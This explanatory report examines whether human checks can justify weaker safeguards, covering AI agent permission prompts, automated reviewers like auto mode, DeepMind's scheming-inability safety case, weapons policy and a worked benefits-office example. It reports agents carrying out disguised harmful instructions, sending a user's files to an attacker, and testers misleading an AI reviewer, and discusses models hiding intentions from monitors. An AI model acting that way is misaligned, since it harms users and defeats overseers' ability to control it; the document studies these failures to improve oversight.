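A test with planted errors gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

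| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. Since they had not influenced each other, some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous, like the hard errors in the benefits office.

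The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers were working in a practice environment, and a programmer protecting their own company's database might check more carefully. The result is a reason to be wary of routine approval, but it doesn't show how well someone would review a single important request with plenty of time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

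Many commands run without a person approving them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had written similarly broad exceptions. A safety argument may therefore rely on users approving each action when many of them have switched that setting off.

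### Limits on what an agent can reach

A developer can instead restrict what the agent can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes human oversight as essential in some safety-critical uses but often impractical, because decisions may come too quickly and people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. It also describes sandboxing, which limits an agent's direct effects on the world, for example by preventing it from posting online or editing a computer's files. Sandboxing can prevent harm even if nobody notices that an action is dangerous, but it also prevents the agent from doing jobs that require that access.

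Bengio and colleagues do not rank the two, and note little evidence of how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI.

Limits on an agent's access are especially useful when the user makes the mistake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions disguised as routine work. Anthropic repeated the instructions 25 times, and the agent carried them out 24 times. Asking the employee for approval would probably have achieved little, but limits on the agent's access to files and the network could have prevented the harm.

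Technical limits can fail too. In a case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, an agent sent a user's files to an attacker through a service that its restrictions allowed by design. Anthropic has since tightened that connection. Isolating an agent can also weaken another safeguard, because a customer's security software may be unable to monitor the agent's actions. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

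The right balance depends partly on the users. Anthropic could initially rely on approvals in Claude Code because most users were programmers who could read the commands. It didn't expect the same of people using Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, so it ran that agent's code inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. By the deletion test, the approvals in the first version of Claude Code were replacing a sandbox. Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), and said it had reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use.

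### Automated review in place of the user

In April 2026 OpenAI added a second step to its sandbox. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, another AI model approves or rejects it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

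The same proportions would greatly reduce the work of supervising the 20 agents in the earlier example:

| Arrangement | Requests reaching a person each hour | Reviewing time needed each hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 1,200 | 40 hours |
| A person approves only actions outside the sandbox | 86 | 2.9 hours |
| An AI model reviews those actions first | 0.36 | 43 seconds |

In the last arrangement, a person gets about one request every three hours and can examine it properly. But they see only requests that the automated reviewer has rejected. If the reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous action, no person sees it before it takes effect.

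Anthropic made a similar change. It introduced auto mode, an automated review, as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

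Auto mode lets users work longer without interruption. Business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes, though keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect the kinds of work they used each for.

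Users who let a classifier approve an agent's actions for them lose the judgement of someone who knows what they asked for. When Anthropic first tested its classifier on real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17% of them, though there were only 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user could have said immediately whether they had. Anthropic described this early version as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

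OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to check their own agents, so the checker and the agent may share weaknesses. Anthropic makes its classifier less dependent on the agent by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

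Better safeguards can also encourage a company to take larger risks. In its article on containment, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. It argues that failures have become less likely and the benefits larger, but acknowledges that the potential damage has grown. Whether the access is worth the risk depends on how much the new safeguards catch, as it would if Anthropic relied on a person instead.

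### Google DeepMind's safety case

The Google DeepMind safety case mentioned earlier relied mainly on tests of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but assumptions about human oversight determined what those tests had to show. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that stealthy.

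Without human oversight, even a much less stealthy model might be dangerous, so the same test results would not be enough. The oversight therefore let DeepMind set a lower standard for the model.

The outside reviewers objected that nobody could assess this oversight, because DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or what authority they would have. They also expected oversight to weaken in practice, because companies save money by reviewing less, people become more trusting over time, and the number of reviewers is unlikely to grow as fast as the AI's output. If AI systems also help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring is no longer an independent safeguard.

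*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also challenges the claim that ordinary oversight has worked well for people, since mistakes can do great damage without any stealth. In 2012 a faulty software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

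The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage, but they show that one change can do enormous damage after passing ordinary controls.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. Its safety case had acknowledged several of the same weaknesses, including that companies might trust AI more than employees or supervise it less to save money. DeepMind still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable. They praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to make a real decision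 or only as research.

### Human judgment and testing in Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software. That wording does not support shortening the testing on the grounds that an operator will be present.

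The word "appropriate" doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve every target, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to an officer may fall outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. The American exemption for medical software creates a similar problem when a doctor makes the final decision.

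On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. That set a deadline of September 3, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. A new version may since have replaced the 2023 text.

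In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned against a revision that compresses testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Each change would make the other more harmful, because if the Pentagon tested a weapon less, its operators would have more errors to catch and would know less about when to expect them.

Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill in June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would make some of the testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, but doesn't spell out what human judgment would involve. A commander could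 therefore meet the requirement without anyone measuring how many wrong targets officers reject.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released official findings by November 26.

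During the war, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

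A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour. If each took one officer half an hour to review (an invented figure), the military would need about 21 officers working around the clock, which a large force could provide. The pace therefore doesn't prove that officers approved targets without examining them, or that they had enough time to examine them. Either conclusion would require knowing how many people were reviewing and how much work they had done before the war.

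If the reports about outdated intelligence are correct, more time might not have helped. An officer who checked a proposed target against the same old record would have found a match, however long they looked. Someone would have needed newer information, such as a recent image of the building, to catch the error, and the authority to stop the strike.

The public evidence doesn't show whether AI proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or had no part in its selection. It also doesn't show what the person who approved the strike saw, or whether the reported warnings reached them. Until an official account covers these points, no one can say whether the human check failed because of the software, the intelligence or the way the military organised the work.

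## How to decide whether a human check may justify a weaker safeguard

An organisation that has measured how well its human check works still has to decide how much weight to give the result. It can give the check no credit, credit up to a fixed limit, or as much credit as the evidence supports. Suppose reviewers at the benefits office stop 95% of the cheaper system's errors in a careful test. If the office gives the check no credit, it has to plan for 5,000 wrong decisions a year and will prefer the better system. If it credits the check with at most a tenfold reduction in errors, it can plan for 500. If it accepts the test result in full, it can plan for 250.

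Each rule has a precedent. The 2012 European edition of the medical device standard gave no credit for warnings about residual risk. British inspectors ordinarily cap the credit for a plant operator at a factor of 10, and car makers may rate drivers on test results. Giving no credit is the easiest rule to enforce, because nobody has to measure the reviewers, but it treats careful and careless teams alike. Giving full credit for a test result gives a careful team more credit, but it only makes sense if the test was realistic and the team still performs as well as it did when tested. A cap limits the excess credit when a test overstates the team's ability, though the number is partly arbitrary.

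### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green argues for starting from the assumption that a human check does not justify a weaker safeguard. He surveyed 41 documents, of which 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed American tools that score the risk posed by criminal defendants or the risk to children. Twenty documents restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

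He found the policies by searching for recent laws and following up academic papers and news stories, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. The policies do include some of the best-known laws. None of them required anyone to test how people and the algorithm performed together before an agency began using it. Most of the hiring rules described earlier are newer, but they don't require such a test either.

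The first flaw Green finds, mentioned earlier, is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Anyone who wants officials to disagree with the machine more often should therefore ask which decisions those officials would change.

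Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, but Green identifies three requirements for reviewers in them: authority to overrule the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority, but neither explanations nor training reliably produces the understanding or attention. Green also reports a better result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. This mixed evidence is a reason to test each arrangement rather than assume that all of them fail.

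The second flaw is that if people don't catch the errors, a promise of oversight makes a poor algorithm look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges deciding sentences to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of concerns to accompany each score and relied on judges' discretion. It also upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

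Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that the worries about its accuracy remain if it can. In effect, he applies the deletion test to the ruling. If the court would not accept COMPAS without a judge's discretion, it had little evidence for accepting the tool with that discretion.

That goes too far as a general rule, because an algorithm that nobody should use alone can still help people who are better at the task than it is, as the bird-identification experiment showed. The court's mistake was to assume that judges would use the score well without asking for evidence.

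Oversight policies also shift the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose investigators caught 90% of its wrong matches and kept all the right ones. Of every 100 matches, they would still accept about ten wrong ones and only four right ones, so even a tenfold reduction in errors is not much help when the system is that inaccurate to begin with.

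Some systems would be objectionable even if they made no errors, and a catch rate has no bearing on that objection. Green gives the example of algorithms that expand surveillance or violate human rights, and points out that better oversight would only make them harder to oppose.

### His proposal for approving an algorithm

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with a decision by the institution, in two stages. An agency would first write a report to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be ruled out from the start. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and whether the algorithm is trustworthy given what is at stake. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code, training data and development.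 His answers can be set out like this:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, largely or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only as far as research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only as far as research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

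If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public to find problems, followed by experiments with the staff who will do the job. The agency would also have to plan ongoing monitoring. It would bear the burden of proof because Green thinks people should assume that oversight doesn't work until someone shows that it does.

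In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has followed a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. Its departments must publish a report on each proposed use and get the city council's permission.

This is less strict than giving human review no credit at all. Green argues that having a reviewer does not excuse a bad algorithm, but that an imperfect one could be acceptable if research shows that it helps people decide. The weakness of laboratory research is that participants are usually fresh, whereas the testers who approved Claude Code's actions caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. A good laboratory result justifies a trial in the workplace, but not yet a weaker safeguard.

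### What European advisers recommend

The EDPS takes a similar view in its 2025 paper, which offers practical advice, not a legal interpretation. The paper says that oversight should complement a system and not compensate for its weaknesses. This is hard to apply literally, because a reviewer who corrects an error has compensated for it. It makes more sense as advice that whoever builds or buys a system should not leave a fault in place just because a reviewer might catch its effects.

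The EDPS paper also has a more practical rule that an organisation should presume decisions are automated if its staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then treat the system as if it were operating autonomously, while still providing effective oversight. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. An agreement rate can't show whether officers trusted the system too much, but under the presumption, the police would have to show either that VioGén was good enough to operate without officers or that officers were really making the decisions.

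On November 16, 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, jointly published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that existing laws should not be compromised. In their view, lower-risk uses of AI may advance faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. Requiring all three is hard to reconcile with the idea that oversight can justify less testing. The statement is advice, however, and an office still has to judge which of its decisions are hard to reverse.

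The statement also calls for protecting human agency. DG Humana, an American non-profit, asks whose agency that means in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The paper describes an imagined housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. The clerk may move any name but can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to reach the clerk. An organisation could call this oversight and give the clerk all the authority the law requires without protecting anyone on the list.

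### What a ban on credit would cost

An organisation could spend the money for a better safeguard on something else, such as more human review. Suppose the better benefits system costs €300,000 a year more than the cheaper one and makes 4,000 fewer mistakes, so preventing each mistake costs €75. If reviewers would have caught 60% of those mistakes anyway, the extra money prevents only the 1,600 they would have missed, at about €190 each. The same sum would buy 7,500 hours of reviewing at €40 an hour, which would raise the review time for each claim from 2.4 minutes to 6.9.

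The office might reasonably prefer the extra reviewing if tests showed that it prevented more mistakes. The danger is that the office keeps the savings while claimants suffer the errors. If a wrong refusal costs someone a month's rent, €190 is a low price for preventing it. The office should count the claimant's loss even though it doesn't appear in the office's budget.

Engineers give human operators credit as a safeguard, with good reason, because an operator may cope with an event that no designer foresaw. But chemical plants have to meet certain conditions before they can claim that credit, and many office reviewers would fail them. Engineering practice therefore supports limiting the credit for human checks at least as much as giving it.

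Giving human review no credit could also make it worse. If having reviewers doesn't let the office choose a cheaper system, a manager who has to cut costs will see them as an expense with no return. The manager has a reason to pay for their training and time if the office may keep the cheaper system only while they pass their tests.

Once the saving is in the budget, however, the manager may not want to learn that the reviewers are failing, so someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result should run the tests. Regulators can protect funding for oversight another way, by requiring oversight without letting anyone use it to weaken other safeguards. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach.

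The most serious objection to a strict standard is that it may preserve a manual process that is worse than the algorithm. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. That is true, but an unfunded reform won't help this year's claimants. The fair comparison is between the system and what the organisation would actually do without it.

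These replies justify giving a human check some credit, but only if the check has been tested and the system is not so bad that it depends entirely on its reviewers.

### A decision procedure

An organisation can combine the three rules by giving no credit when it sets the minimum standard, requiring evidence for any credit above that, and capping the total:

1. Name the safeguard that would become weaker. Write down the accuracy requirement, test or device that the organisation would insist on if nobody checked the results, and what it would cost. If nobody can name one, look for an alternative before going further.

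2. Set the floor. Decide how many errors would be tolerable with the human check assumed absent. One way is to estimate the harm that would build up between the day the check fails and the day someone notices, and ask whether the organisation could put it right. Harms that it can't undo need a stricter floor of their own. If a use would be wrong even without errors, reject it here.

3. Require a measured catch rate. Plant realistic errors in the normal workload, and use the cautious end of the result instead of the average. Also count the correct decisions that reviewers reverse, and any harm that happens before they act. The EDPS gives the example of people whom police stop because of a system's output and release after an officer has looked at the case. The check worked, but the police still stopped an innocent person.

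4. Check independence. Sort the missed errors by type and find out whether the system and the reviewers fail on the same cases. Ask what a reviewer can learn that the system doesn't know. If one person provides two of the checks, count that person once.

5. Cap the credit. Assume that reviewers reduce errors by a factor of 10 at most, even if a test suggests more, because staff, workloads and software all change after it.

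6. Record who accepts the risk. Name a manager who has the power to refuse the system and the budget to improve it. The reviewers have neither, so their signatures on individual cases don't count.

The last step has a parallel in the EU's code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that these companies must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must also have enough money, staff, information and computing power. In a benefits office, the governing board could oversee the risk, the head of benefits could own it, a small team of analysts could monitor it, and the internal auditors could check everyone's work.

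The catch rate in step 3 may not be the right measure for every arrangement. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding things oversight can achieve: people may take over when a system fails, find errors in its output, or work with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. The catch rate measures the second. A company that expects people to take over from a failed system has to time the takeover instead, and one that claims the pair does better has to test the person alone, the system alone and the two together.

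### The benefits office decides

The office's decision depends on facts that differ from place to place. Assume that:

- caseworkers who decide claims by hand get 3% of them wrong;
- the cheaper system is ready now, and the better one will be ready in a year;
- the office spends the €300,000 it saves during that year on reviewing, so each claim gets 6.9 minutes;
- a second caseworker confirms every override, so reviewers rarely reverse a correct decision.

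The office is making two decisions. If it bought the cheaper system permanently, it would be relying on reviewers instead of the better system's accuracy. If it used the cheaper system only for the coming year, it would be replacing a caseworker's own decision on each claim with a quick review.

The office sets the floor at 6%. It handles about 8,300 claims a month, so if the reviewers stopped working properly and nobody noticed for a month, a system that got 6% of claims wrong would make about 500 wrong decisions, compared with about 250 by caseworkers deciding by hand. The office concludes that it could trace and correct the extra 250. It also decides that the system may wrongly refuse all support in no more than 0.2% of claims, because someone with no income can lose their home before an appeal succeeds. The cheaper system meets both limits, with 5% of claims wrong overall and 0.15% wrongly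 refused all support.

In a test at the planned pace, the reviewers catch 82 of 100 planted errors. The office can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is above about 74%, so it uses that figure, which is below the 90% cap. If the reviewers had caught all 100, the test would have supported a rate of 97%, but the office would have used 90%.

Sorting the errors by type makes the result less reassuring. Reviewers caught 62 of 64 errors involving missing or outdated documents, but only 20 of 36 in which the system had misread irregular earnings. The same confusing payslips evidently misled both the system and the reviewers. The office tells reviewers to phone claimants with irregular earnings before approving a decision, but it doesn't give the review more credit until another test shows that the calls help.

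For the better system, the office assumes a catch rate of only 40%, because its errors are rarer and probably harder to spot. The options then look like this:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 100,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide by hand | 3,000 |
| Cheaper system, no credit for reviewers | 5,000 |
| Cheaper system, reviewers credited with 74% | 1,300 |
| Better system, no credit for reviewers | 1,000 |
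| Better system, reviewers credited with 40% | 600 |

The office should order the better system. Reviewers of the cheaper system would have to catch at least 88% of its errors to match the last row, and the test doesn't show that they can. They don't even reach the 80% they would need to match the better system without reviewers.

Until the better system arrives, the office should use the cheaper one with reviewers, which leaves 1,300 wrong decisions instead of 3,000. A rule against giving credit for human review would have kept caseworkers deciding claims for the year, because the cheaper system's 5% error rate without review is worse than the caseworkers' 3%. About 1,700 more people would then have received a wrong decision.

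Different facts would change the answer. If the better system were ready now, the office would have no reason to use the cheaper one. If caseworkers got only 1% of claims wrong, the office should let them keep handling claims until the better system arrived. If the €300,000 went to another department, reviewers would have 2.4 minutes for each claim, and the office would have to repeat the test at that pace before counting their review as a safeguard.

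The head of benefits signs a record of the decision that includes the expected 1,300 errors, the test results and the weakness on irregular earnings. The office publishes the record, as Green would want. The approval expires after 12 months, even if the better system is late, so that the temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent without a decision.

### What to monitor

The credit is based on the reviewers' performance in one test, so the office has to keep testing them. It plants 50 errors a month, or about one in every 170 files. Airports use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The system adds images of fictional threats, such as weapons, to X-rays of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The benefits office could also give its reviewers immediate feedback, but it would have to keep varying the errors so that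 reviewers don't learn to recognise the planted ones.

The office also measures how long reviewers spend on each file. A falling average can reveal a problem before the next test does.

Each month, senior caseworkers re-examine a sample of overrides to see which were right. If more than half are wrong, the reviewers are creating more errors than they remove. Every quarter, they also decide 600 finished claims again without seeing the earlier answers. The EDPS warns that samples find errors only after people have been affected and can miss a problem that affects a small group. It recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The office could therefore add more claims with irregular earnings to the sample, as long as it reports them separately so that they don't distort the overall figure.

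The office should check every working day that it has enough reviewers, because the plan requires about 46 hours of reviewing a day for 400 claims. If illness leaves only 23 hours, the office can properly review only 200 claims. It should hold the rest or have caseworkers decide them by hand, and it can make provisional payments to people who would otherwise go without.

Numbers alone may not be enough to explain a problem. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, calls human oversight an important but unreliable safeguard, and argues that its quality depends on relationships between people as well as on how one person uses a machine. The office's appeals staff hear from claimants whom the reviewers never meet, so a monthly meeting between the two teams could reveal a kind of error that nobody has thought to plant.

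### When to restore the safeguard or stop the system

The office should choose its triggers before the software goes live, so that nobody can set them to excuse bad results. In the first column of actions below, the office restores part of the old safeguard by sending half of all claims back to caseworkers to decide by hand. In the second, it stops using the software. The figures are examples for this office, not general standards.

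| What the office monitors | Send half the claims to caseworkers | Stop the software |
|---|---|---|
| 50 planted errors a month | Reviewers catch fewer than 35 | Reviewers catch fewer than 25 |
| 600 finished claims decided again each quarter | 14 or more were wrong | 18 or more were wrong |
| Time per claim | The median is below 5 minutes for a week | Reviewers approve a quarter of files in under a minute |
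| Sample of overrides | More than 20% were wrong | More than 50% were wrong |
| Reviewing hours | Below 80% of the plan for a week | Below 50% of the plan for two weeks |
| Software updates | An update makes a new kind of error | An update fails the 6% floor and the office can't return to the old version |

The stopping points come mostly from the comparison with manual work. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the software and its reviewers together get 3% of claims wrong, which is no better than caseworkers deciding by hand. The limit of 18 wrong decisions in 600 is also 3%.

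The office also has to allow for chance. If the reviewers still catch 82% of errors, they have only about a 1% chance of falling below 35 out of 50 in a given month. If their true rate has dropped to 60%, the test will detect the drop about 90% of the time. A stricter trigger would detect smaller declines but would also send claims back to caseworkers more often for no reason. The office should accept a few false alarms, because a missed decline makes people lose their benefits, while a false alarm only causes some delay.

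The internal auditors should be able to act on a trigger without the head of benefits' permission, because the head of benefits has a budget to protect. They should also record every time someone asks them to wait.

All of this depends on the office still having caseworkers who know how to decide a claim. The office therefore can't cut their jobs during the year, which removes much of the saving that made the software attractive. Each reviewer should also spend a day a week deciding claims without the software, to keep up the skills that Bainbridge expected people to lose. If the office doesn't do this and has to stop using the software, it will have 400 claims a day and too few people able to decide them.
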